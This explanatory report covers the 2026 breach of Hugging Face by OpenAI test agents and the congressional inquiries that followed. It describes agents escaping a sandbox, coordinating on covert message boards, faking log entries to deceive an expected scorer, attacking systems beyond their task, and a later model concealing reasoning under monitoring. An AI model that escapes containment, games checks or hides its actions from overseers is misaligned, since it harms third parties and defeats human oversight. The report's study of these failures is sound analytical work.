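# OpenAI's response to Senator Hawley's Hugging Face investigation, and what came of the inquiry

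## The Hugging Face breach and what OpenAI had disclosed by early September 2026

In July 2026, several AI models escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack anyone outside it, and the company did not learn of the attack until a week after it ended.

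On September 9, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. According to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, Hawley gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions and hand over records, and said it was reckless to have kept testing after signs of trouble. When he opened the investigation, OpenAI had been publishing accounts of the breach for seven weeks, and most of the evidence for his charge comes from those accounts.

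### The breach

The models were running as agents, each working alone on a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. The tasks came from ExploitGym, a set of test problems in which a model has to find and use a security flaw in software, then prove it succeeded by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that keep its public models from doing this kind of work, to find out what the models could do without them. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet. So that they could install programs, the agents could still reach one shared service inside OpenAI's research network, a store of software packages called Artifactory.

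*OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on August 26 (the August report), describes how agents used previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet from July 8. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between July 11 and July 13 they moved from those accounts into Hugging Face's production systems, where they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets, collected internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one compromised worker to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

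Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. The agents later attacked OpenAI too, gaining administrator control of part of its research infrastructure on July 19. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

### How it came out

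Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had compromised its infrastructure. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19 a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged odd activity involving internal credentials, which nobody at first connected with Hugging Face. On July 20 staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in its own clean-up, and that its investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server.

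OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21 in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026). It called the episode an unprecedented cyber incident and attributed it to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the breach on July 23, and that the company promised a technical report on July 24 but set no date for it.

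In its July 28 update, OpenAI said the "pre-release" model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that it had since deactivated the model and restricted access to it. OpenAI also disclosed that, besides breaching Hugging Face, the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and that models in other tests had entered "a few" more. It said it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion.

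The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee had already jointly requested a briefing in a July 31 letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They were concerned that the models had escaped and that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice and stop them during the escape.

In early August, OpenAI staff disclosed in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, that the agents had been coordinating through an improvised message board and that the activity leading up to the breach went back to May. The August report followed, along with OpenAI's shorter summary for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which called the breach a "warning shot". Two outside research groups published their own findings the same day.

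### What METR and Redwood Research found

The two groups were METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), gives the best available measure of the incident's scale. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym from July 7, intending them to work in isolation. Roughly 1,200 found and used an unsanctioned message board inside the package service, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of those agents went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

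Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours beforehand, over 90% joined the attack once it was under way. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack fell outside their task. A few refused, including one that OpenAI quoted as calling the activity "clearly unethical".

In July OpenAI said the models attacked Hugging Face because they wanted the test answers and thought the company might have them. METR concluded that the agents attacked it mainly to learn how the automated scorer they expected to face worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, but they thought the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag by the wrong route. Most of their effort went into deceiving it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted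 their flags and passed. OpenAI's summary for general readers agrees with METR about the motive, while the August report still describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

Many of the tasks may have had no legitimate solution. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task, a very large budget and no good way to stop had a strong incentive to look for a workaround that would raise its score.

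OpenAI's logs, the stored record of what the agents wrote, reasoned and did, may be partly false, which matters for anyone who asks for them. METR found that around 7% of the transcripts it examined contained faked actions, where the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases it found were small trials aimed at a scorer the agents imagined, not at human readers. But OpenAI wrote in its August report that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those graders and monitors read a different record from the one METR received.

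### What the outside investigators could not see

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all and questioned nine of its staff. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth around $400,000.

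OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. This left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems that ended on July 19. The agreed scope also excluded whether the safeguards had been adequate, whether OpenAI's own inquiry was sound, and whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. They also could not run the research model, which OpenAI told them was no longer available even to its own researchers.

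The New York Times reported on these terms on September 3. Six days later, Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, relied on its account in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In Blumenthal's (2026) summary, OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit, allowed data from only a single week and limited other access. METR's own description largely supports this. The formal window was longer than a week, but in practice the data covered no more than that. OpenAI did loosen the terms as the work went on. The original plan was two days on site and about 285 selected transcripts, but OpenAI twice invited the team back and supplied a much fuller set after METR pointed out the gaps. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) still listed the six days and the narrow scope among the things OpenAI had not explained.

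The investigation also had weaknesses unrelated to access. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR acknowledged that the agents made mistakes and that it could not rule out deliberate deception by them. It also admitted that, while drafting the report, it had considered the risk that a harsh one would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, but it stood by its conclusions.

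### The warning signs before July 8

Hawley's charge of recklessness depends on what OpenAI knew before the agents escaped, which METR did not examine. The clearest short account comes from a September 2 letter to Altman by Greg Casar, a House Democrat who had been pressing OpenAI for its logs since August. Casar (2026) wrote that agents first breached OpenAI's internet boundary on May 26, that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and that evaluations "were allowed to continue" each time. The August report confirms all three dates, although the last one needs a qualification.

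According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first used a flaw in the package service to reach outside addresses on the evening of May 26. Two weeks earlier, an agent had left the first note for other agents, asking for a missing file. Around the same time as the May 26 activity, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. People at OpenAI had therefore noticed both behaviors involved in the July breach about six weeks before it happened. OpenAI has not said which team this was or whom, if anyone, the team told.

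On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and recognized that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run "was not required", and the agents kept their administrator access for another week. OpenAI disclosed this in one paragraph of the August report. The alarm is missing from the table of key events at the end of that report and from OpenAI's summary for general readers.

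Casar's wording about July 5 is too strong, because responders did act. The agents had generated so much traffic that the package service failed late on July 4, and while restoring it, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they knew about and reported it to the software's maker. OpenAI told METR that it had also paused a number of evaluations in the meantime. It restarted the cyber tests on July 7. METR's earliest transcripts begin at about 21:00 UTC that day, and the August report records an agent reaching the internet at six minutes past midnight. By the following evening, the agents had a new message board.

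OpenAI says in its defense that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand what communication between agents implied. That may well be true, but responders had identified the board on June 27, and another team had seen it in May. By OpenAI's own account, then, people at the company knew about the board, but that knowledge did not reach those who decided to resume. OpenAI conceded something close to this on August 26, when it wrote in the technical document that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and in the summary that they "should have".

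Better monitoring might have made up for the poor communication. OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' chains of thought for signs of misconduct, and it ran them on much of its other work, but it acknowledged that they were not running on these tests. It calculated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That calculation is OpenAI's alone, and it is based on monitors that OpenAI had improved once it knew what to look for.

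This evidence supports the claim that OpenAI saw warning signs and kept testing, but it does not show that anyone at the company foresaw an attack on an outside firm and accepted the risk. Showing that would require the internal messages from late May, June 27 and July 5 to 7, none of which OpenAI had published.

### What the August report left out

OpenAI withheld some details from the August report, though it blacked out no passages. It called one of the affected outside services "Organization 1", did not name its research model, and replaced a file name in a quoted message with a bracket. It gave no reason for these omissions. It also named no employees and did not say who approved the restart on July 7.

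Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted a larger omission, the exact prompt that OpenAI gave the agents. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on this. Forlini also found the document less technical than Hugging Face's own account of July 29, which included code and evidence from its systems. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, complained that the document contained almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words and nothing about what employees were thinking. The complaint about the models' reasoning is a little unfair, because OpenAI quoted a fair number of the agents' messages and thoughts in its summary the same day, but neither document describes what employees were thinking.

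OpenAI gave a reason only for redactions in METR's report, citing intellectual property. The agreement allowed OpenAI to remove any information that was not already public. It removed some background on how it had trained and used the research model, as well as figures such as the size of the agents' budgets. It also allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of raw reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private version, and METR paraphrased others. METR stated that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to METR's conclusions. METR could at least report that the prompt instructed agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that other approaches would fail.

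Some basic questions still had no public answer at the start of September. Casar had raised several of these after a reply from OpenAI that he judged insufficient. He asked how many times OpenAI's models had gained unauthorized internet access during training or testing, what had happened to the data and credentials the models took, and whether OpenAI had informed law enforcement or any government agency. He also asked how the company had rated the models under its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for grading dangerous capabilities, and whether it had the required safeguards in place before the test began.

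### The posts on a German website

In his letter of September 9, the same day as Hawley's, Blumenthal raised an earlier episode. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site for weeks to communicate with one another. According to the researchers, the agents had shared ways around their restrictions and used anonymity tools, and may have tried to pass themselves off as the site's administrators. The researchers also suggested that OpenAI had learned of the site by June and had cut off the agents' access. Blumenthal asked the company when it had found out and why it had not disclosed the episode.

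Neither the August report nor OpenAI's summary mentions the site. At this point, the claim that OpenAI knew by June was an inference by outsiders, and nobody had produced an internal record to confirm it. The inference was plausible, because people interviewed by METR had said that these models had been improvising several kinds of message boards since at least May, and OpenAI's July 28 update had already mentioned public text-sharing sites among the services its agents used. The Next Web reported that researchers had since counted at least ten more sites that OpenAI had not disclosed.

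## What Hawley's letter demanded, and what legal force it had

Hawley wrote to Altman on Wednesday, September 9, as chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census. News reports disagree slightly about the day. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, put the letter on Tuesday, but the copy the news site CyberScoop posted with the story has September 9 in its title. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press story, says Hawley launched the investigation on Thursday, the day both stories appeared. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, a Reuters report, gives the date as September 9.

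### The questions and the records

Hawley gave OpenAI 22 days to answer 16 questions and hand over documents. Press reports describe the questions by subject but do not list them. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the first report of the letter, they concerned the Hugging Face incident and the steps OpenAI took in response. OpenAI had already published a good deal about the technical side of the breach but much less about its own decisions.

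Kapko reported that Hawley wanted detailed internal communications, extensive technical information, and the reasoning behind OpenAI leaders' decisions around the time of the hack. Reuters reported that he also requested records of the company's policies and procedures and of how it handled rogue AI activity. Axios noted that the request for policies went well beyond this one incident.

The internal communications are probably the most valuable item. The August report did not say whom staff told after noticing the message board in May, or who approved restarting the tests in July. The Next Web singled out these two questions as the most worth asking. Emails and chat messages from those weeks could answer both, and they would be harder to polish than a written answer from the company's lawyers.

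Technical records could serve as a check on OpenAI's account of the agents' behavior, which outsiders had so far examined only in part. Before Hawley sought these records, Casar had asked OpenAI for its logs in August and did not get them.

The policies could show whether OpenAI had a written rule that required staff to stop the tests. If it did, letting them continue would point to a failure of discipline. Otherwise, the fault would lie with whoever was responsible for writing such a rule. The public record did not settle whether one existed.

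Hawley also wrote that Americans deserved the details of "other incidents of AI models going rogue". He may have meant other episodes at OpenAI, or the breaches that Anthropic and Meta had reported since July. OpenAI could hardly produce its competitors' records, so the phrase makes sense as a demand on OpenAI only if it refers to OpenAI's own incidents.

### Testing Hawley's charges

Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless". Reuters summarized the charge as OpenAI continuing to test after it had detected rogue behavior, and Axios as OpenAI failing to take more drastic action after researchers knew their agents had gone rogue. The facts support both summaries. Responders let the test run continue after the June 27 alarm. They acted much more firmly on July 5, but the tests resumed within days.

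The word "reckless" is harder to justify on the public evidence. In law, people are reckless if they know of a serious risk and go ahead anyway, and merely negligent if they should have known of it but did not. OpenAI maintains that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board. If that is true, their conduct looks more like negligence, and Hawley's charge would depend on what the June responders understood and whether they passed it on. The internal communications he requested might show this.

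Hawley's complaint that OpenAI "redacted many important details" is fair if "redacted" is read loosely to mean "omitted." OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt given to the agents or the names of those who approved the restart, and both are important. But its August report had no blacked-out passages. The actual redactions were in METR's report.

Hawley's best-supported charge is that the outside investigators "had limited visibility into the circumstances leading to the attack and its aftermath". METR and Redwood had said much the same, and TechSpot noted that the earlier incidents and OpenAI's response were both outside their scope. Hawley also faulted OpenAI for not giving the investigators more resources, but this charge is weaker because OpenAI had loosened its terms as the work went on.

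### Extinction and liability

Much of the letter's publicity came from its discussion of existential risk from AI, which had little to do with Hugging Face. Hawley told Altman that three Anthropic researchers had said publicly that week that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all human beings within the next decade. He said he would investigate the hack "along with growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products".

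The warnings were real, but Hawley's summary may oversimplify them. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on September 8 that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed in a reply and put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. Kapko attributes that figure to Hubinger alone, and Reuters counted two researchers rather than three. Neither man reported anything new about the July breach.

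The most obvious reason for Hawley to bring them in was publicity, since Coxon's post had gone viral the day before. There was also a legal reason, although Hawley is not reported to have given it. The Supreme Court has long held that Congress may investigate only in support of its power to make laws, and a subcommittee must also stay within the subjects the Senate has assigned to it. An AI system that could cause a catastrophe is a more obvious subject for a panel on disaster management than a cybersecurity test at a private company. Hawley drew that connection himself when he asked what would happen if AI agents hacked into critical infrastructure, banks or utilities.

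The investigation could also support a bill of Hawley's. He and Senator Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025, according to *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), from Blumenthal's office. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to submit information to the Department of Energy before deploying a system, and the department would collect data on the likelihood of accidents, including loss of control. The Hugging Face breach is a good example of the risks the two senators had in mind.

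Hawley asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" Existing law does not clearly answer this. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. OpenAI's agents did that, but they are not legal persons, and nobody has shown that any human at OpenAI intended it. A prosecutor would have to argue that the company showed intent by running the agents when it knew what they were likely to do.

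A civil suit is easier, because Hugging Face, or a customer whose data the agents had taken, could sue OpenAI for negligence and would need to prove only that the company had failed to take reasonable care. The word "reckless" matters here because many states allow punitive damages for reckless conduct but not for ordinary carelessness. Evidence that Hawley obtained and published could therefore help people suing OpenAI, which gave its lawyers a reason to be careful about what they handed over.

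### Blumenthal's separate letter

Blumenthal, who had sponsored the AI bill with Hawley, wrote to Altman separately on the same day and set an earlier deadline, September 24. He asked seven numbered questions, some in several parts, and most went beyond the events of July.

Hawley wanted a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and engaged in unauthorized activity, including hacking or coordinating among themselves. He justified the request by citing Time magazine, which had quoted an OpenAI staffer as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". He also asked for every website and channel the agents had used to coordinate, and for an explanation of how OpenAI had missed nearly 20,000 posts over several weeks. If OpenAI answered in full, the lists would show whether the Hugging Face breach was an isolated incident or the worst of many.

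Blumenthal's questions about the outside investigation were more specific than Hawley's are reported to have been. He asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood anything they requested, why it had supplied data from only a limited period, and whether it had given them data on the German website. He also asked whether they had unrestricted access to the prompt logs and the logs of how OpenAI had launched and managed the agents, covering the whole operation. METR's report had already partly answered these questions.

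Two of Blumenthal's questions concerned GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on September 3, less than a week earlier. He said OpenAI had disclosed that Astra was "less monitorable" than its predecessors and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it knew it was being monitored. He asked why the company had released such a model only weeks after the breach. He also asked what it had done to assess "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", technical changes that let a model do more of its reasoning in internal calculations that it never writes out. METR had relied largely on the agents' written reasoning to work out why they attacked Hugging Face, and researchers who had worked on that investigation warned that Astra's design could make a similar one harder.

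Blumenthal's last question was about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations to the company's board. He asked when the committee learned of the breaches, what part it played in the investigation, and whether the company had rejected or failed to carry out any of its recommendations.

Axios, Reuters and Kapko do not mention Astra or the Safety and Security Committee when describing Hawley's questions. Blumenthal did not ask for internal messages. Apart from any rejected recommendations, he asked for nearly nothing but explanations and lists that OpenAI would write itself, so he would have had to rely on the company's own account for much of it. Hawley's request for original records was the better way to find out who knew what.

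A third senator, Maryland Democrat Chris Van Hollen, called on Altman on September 10 to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information that would let them assess OpenAI's models. ABC News reported that he cited the Hugging Face attack.

### What a letter can and cannot compel

None of these letters was legally binding. A senator's letter is a request, even when a chairman signs it, sets a deadline and calls it an investigation, so OpenAI could have ignored Hawley's without breaking any law. The Next Web noted that recipients often respond to such letters with documents that answer none of the questions.

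When Casar wrote to OpenAI in August, for example, the company replied on August 31 by pointing him to its Black Hat talk, its blog post, the outside assessments and its technical reports, all of which were already public. Casar called the response insufficient and wrote again, but he could do little else as a member of the minority party in the House.

Inquiries still usually begin with letters. In September 2025, when Hawley led a Judiciary subcommittee inquiry into the harm that chatbots do to children, he held a hearing and then wrote to several technology companies, including OpenAI, for documents (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). In 2026, he extended an investigation of surveillance cameras by writing to three more manufacturers. Companies often cooperate to avoid a subpoena or a hostile hearing,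 and they negotiate over what to provide.

A subpoena is a legally binding order to testify or hand over records. OpenAI had already received one over the breach from the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026), which announced it on August 24. Alabama had first joined a group of states in sending a letter, then moved from that request to an order within the month.

Unlike most of the other members of Congress who wrote to OpenAI, Hawley could issue a subpoena. Blumenthal and Van Hollen could not do so on their own in a Senate with a Republican majority. Hawley's chairmanship therefore mattered more than his party. The Next Web emphasized that he was a Republican, saying that pressure had until then come from Democrats and state officials, but a Republican chairman had already co-signed the House request for a briefing in July.

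### How a subpoena works

The Senate's standing rules give subpoena power to its committees and subcommittees, and each committee decides how to use it. Under the Homeland Security Committee's long-standing rule, the chairman needs the approval of the ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party. The chairman can also issue the subpoena if the ranking member does not object within 72 hours, excluding weekends. If the ranking member objects, the chairman can put the subpoena to a committee vote, which the majority normally wins.

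Subcommittees have more freedom, because the committee has traditionally let each one adopt its own subpoena rules. A subcommittee must notify the chairman and ranking member of the full committee and then wait 48 hours, again excluding weekends, but it can skip the wait if its own chairman certifies that the matter is urgent. Under these rules, Hawley could have had a subpoena ready within days of a missed deadline. Democrats were unlikely to stop him, since many of them were demanding the same information, so the main obstacle would have been reluctance in his own party.

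OpenAI would have had few ways to resist in court at that stage. The Supreme Court held in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) that the Constitution protects lawmakers from suits to block a subpoena issued in a legitimate investigation. A company that objects must generally refuse to comply and wait for Congress to act. It can argue that the subpoena exceeds the committee's authority or is too broad. Trade secrecy is not a legal excuse, although companies often persuade a committee to keep sensitive material confidential.

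If OpenAI had refused, Hawley would have needed the full Senate to punish it. The Senate has two practical ways to enforce a subpoena.

One way to enforce a subpoena is a civil action. The Senate passes a resolution directing its lawyers to sue in the federal court in Washington, and a judge decides whether the subpoena is valid. If it is, the judge orders the company to comply and can impose penalties until it does. This is the better route for an investigator who wants the documents, but it is slow. In October 2015, another subcommittee of the Homeland Security Committee issued a subpoena to the head of Backpage, a classified advertising website. The Senate voted 96 to 0 the following March to go to court, and the judge ordered compliance in August 2016, ten months after the subpoena. The Congress in which Hawley wrote his letter was due to end on January 3, 2027, three months after his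 deadline.

The other is criminal contempt, in which the Senate votes to refer the case to the U.S. attorney for the District of Columbia, who can seek an indictment. Deliberately defying a congressional subpoena is a misdemeanor that carries up to a year in jail. In 2024 the Senate referred Ralph de la Torre, the head of the hospital company Steward Health Care, for prosecution after he failed to appear at a hearing despite a subpoena. A prosecution punishes the refusal but does not by itself produce any records. In practice the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, so in 2026 the decision would have rested with the Trump administration.

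As a third method, the Senate can technically order the arrest of someone who defies it and hold its own trial, but neither house of Congress has used that power since the 1930s.

### False answers and destroyed records

OpenAI did not have to answer the letter, but it could not legally lie if it did. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in an investigation conducted under the authority of a congressional committee or subcommittee, even if the statement is voluntary and not under oath. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison.

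Because the statute refers to a committee's authority, it probably covered any answers OpenAI gave Senator Hawley, whose office announced the investigation in his capacity as chairman. Blumenthal signed his letter simply as a senator, so a false answer to him might not have been a crime under this statute, though it would have been politically disastrous.

Leaving information out of a reply is usually lawful. The same statute forbids concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but the federal appeals court in Washington held in *United States v. Safavian* (2008) that this applies only when someone has a specific legal duty to disclose the fact. A letter of request creates no such duty. OpenAI could therefore answer six questions and skip ten, or send Hawley links to its own blog, as long as what it told him was true.

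The obstruction laws go somewhat further. Corruptly obstructing a congressional inquiry is a crime, again with a maximum of five years, and the definition of "corruptly" includes making misleading statements and withholding or destroying documents for an improper purpose. No subpoena is necessary, and another appeals court held in *United States v. Mitchell* (1989) that an inquiry can qualify without a formal vote. Openly declining a voluntary request is not obstruction, but secretly deleting the messages from early July to keep them from Hawley very likely would be. A separate law against destroying records to keep them out of an official proceeding, including one before Congress, carries up to 20 years.

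If OpenAI had given Hawley transcripts containing commands the agents had faked, without knowing that they were false, it would have committed no crime, because the law punishes only knowing falsehood. But the company had known since August 26 that some of its logs might be unreliable, so its safest course would have been to hand them over with a warning.

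## OpenAI's first public replies and the September 30 hearing that Altman did not attend

OpenAI first replied to Hawley through reporters on September 10, the day news of his letter broke. A spokesperson told Kapko that the breach had been an important moment for AI safety and a warning about the risks of increasingly capable AI "across the industry". The spokesperson added that OpenAI had "conducted an extensive investigation" and published a detailed report on what happened, what it learned and how it was strengthening its security and alignment practices. ABC News identifies the spokesperson as Nate Evans and gives the same statement as OpenAI's response to Van Hollen, who, unlike Hawley, had asked for access for federal cybersecurity agencies.

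The statement addresses only one of Hawley's charges, that OpenAI left important details out of the August report. Evans called the report detailed. Both descriptions are fair, because the report traces the agents' movements closely but omits who approved the July 7 restart.

Evans did not respond to the charge of recklessness, and the document he pointed to doesn't help OpenAI much there, because it confirms that testing continued after the warnings. He did not address Hawley's complaint about the outside investigators either, although OpenAI had a partial answer, since it had loosened its terms for them as they worked. He also did not say who should be liable when an agent goes rogue, or whether OpenAI had had other undisclosed incidents.

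The phrase "across the industry" was accurate, since Anthropic and Meta had reported breaches by their own agents, but Hawley was asking about decisions people at OpenAI had made.

OpenAI's press statement was too short to answer 16 questions, and the company still had three weeks to reply properly. But it had given Casar much the same response in August, referring him to material it had already published. Evans did not say whether Hawley would get anything more.

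### The invitation to Altman

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on the afternoon of Wednesday, September 30, the day before OpenAI's answers were due. Its full title was "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs, *Rogue AI*, 2026). Five witnesses testified, none from OpenAI or any other frontier model developer.

Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had received the invitation on Friday, which would have been September 25. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties in both chambers, and that it looked forward to working with Hawley on federal safety legislation.

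These accounts are compatible. OpenAI did not deny that Altman had declined, and Hawley is not known to have disputed the date. The spokesperson's mention of Friday implies the notice was too short, but the spokesperson did not say so in the statement or offer another date or executive.

No Senate rule sets how early a committee must invite a witness. The standing rules require most committees to announce a hearing at least a week ahead, unless they find good cause to move faster. Committees must also collect each witness's written statement at least a day before the appearance. An invitation on September 25 would have reached OpenAI two days after the normal deadline for announcing the hearing, and would have left Altman the weekend, Monday and Tuesday to prepare a statement. That is tight for the head of a company under investigation, whose lawyers would want to review the statement closely.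 Committee staff often contact witnesses informally before sending a formal invitation, but neither side has said whether that happened here.

Altman had testified to senators in May 2023, before a Judiciary subcommittee on which Hawley was the senior Republican, and again in May 2025. In September 2026 he had better reasons to stay away, because anything he said under oath could conflict with the written answers due the next day, and people suing OpenAI could use it. OpenAI did not give either reason for his absence. A legal advocacy group had sued over the breach on September 29, and OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" while acknowledging that the breach was serious, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

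Altman's private meetings with senators were a poor substitute for testimony, because he was not under oath and the public has no record of anything he told them about the breach. Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*, reported that he was meeting senators as early as July 29, a little more than a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility. OpenAI said its more recent meetings were about federal policy, which is a different subject from who decided to restart the tests.

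Altman broke no law by declining, because invitations to testify, like letters of request, are voluntary. But without him, nobody at the hearing could speak for the people who had handled the June and July warnings.

### What the witnesses added about the breach

Chris Painter, the president of METR, knew more about the breach than any other witness. Liu reports that he went through METR's main findings, except that he said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, while METR's report had said tens of thousands.

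Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs and disguising how they had completed their tasks. He called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal". METR had reached the same conclusion in August, but senators who had read only OpenAI's July statements would have thought the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal test answers.

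If the agents were mainly trying to mislead whoever checked their work, the transcripts Hawley had requested are weaker evidence than ordinary computer logs. Messages between employees don't have this problem, which is another reason to think they were the most valuable part of his request.

Painter could describe the agents' behavior in detail, but he could say less about recklessness, which fell outside METR's agreed scope. METR had little evidence of its own about the decisions that had let the agents run.

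Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, told the subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people had observed AI systems do. He also called for companies to disclose more about incidents and their models' capabilities, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's ranking member, similarly worried that policymakers did not know how many such incidents had occurred, because companies might never report many of them.

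The sharpest criticism of OpenAI came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. He resigned in 2024, partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told the senators that there had been several rogue swarms and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's infrastructure. He said METR had been allowed to investigate only one incident, with six days on site. He compared this to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.

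The comparison is exaggerated, but Kokotajlo was right about how narrow METR's agreed scope had been.

Kokotajlo also said that the models had apparently undergone some alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, and had scored reasonably well on alignment tests. If so, the charge of recklessness against OpenAI is slightly weaker, because the scores gave it no particular reason to expect misconduct. That defense does not apply to the alarm on June 27, when responders could see what the agents were doing.

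He proposed that Congress require companies to disclose to third parties their incident logs and how much computing power they devote to alignment and control research, LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Such a law would have given investigators a right to some of the records that Hawley was asking OpenAI to provide voluntarily.

### Monitoring agents that can hide their reasoning

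Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies what it calls scheming. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) defines scheming as models knowingly deceiving humans to pursue their own goals while hiding their true capabilities and intentions. Hobbhahn told the senators that researchers already saw such behavior, and that AI capabilities were improving faster than the tools to monitor or control them.

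In a post on the day of the hearing, he gave figures for the first half of that claim. When asked to speed up the code for training a small model, Anthropic's Claude made it 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Claude also led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. These figures show how quickly capabilities were growing but don't measure how quickly monitoring was improving.

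Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways that people could not reliably follow. Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had found that its reasoning was partly not in English and that people could not fully understand it. Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution. Developers could train other models to translate, but he called that "very brittle".

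If future agents think in a form nobody can read, a senator could get every log of an incident and still not know why it happened.

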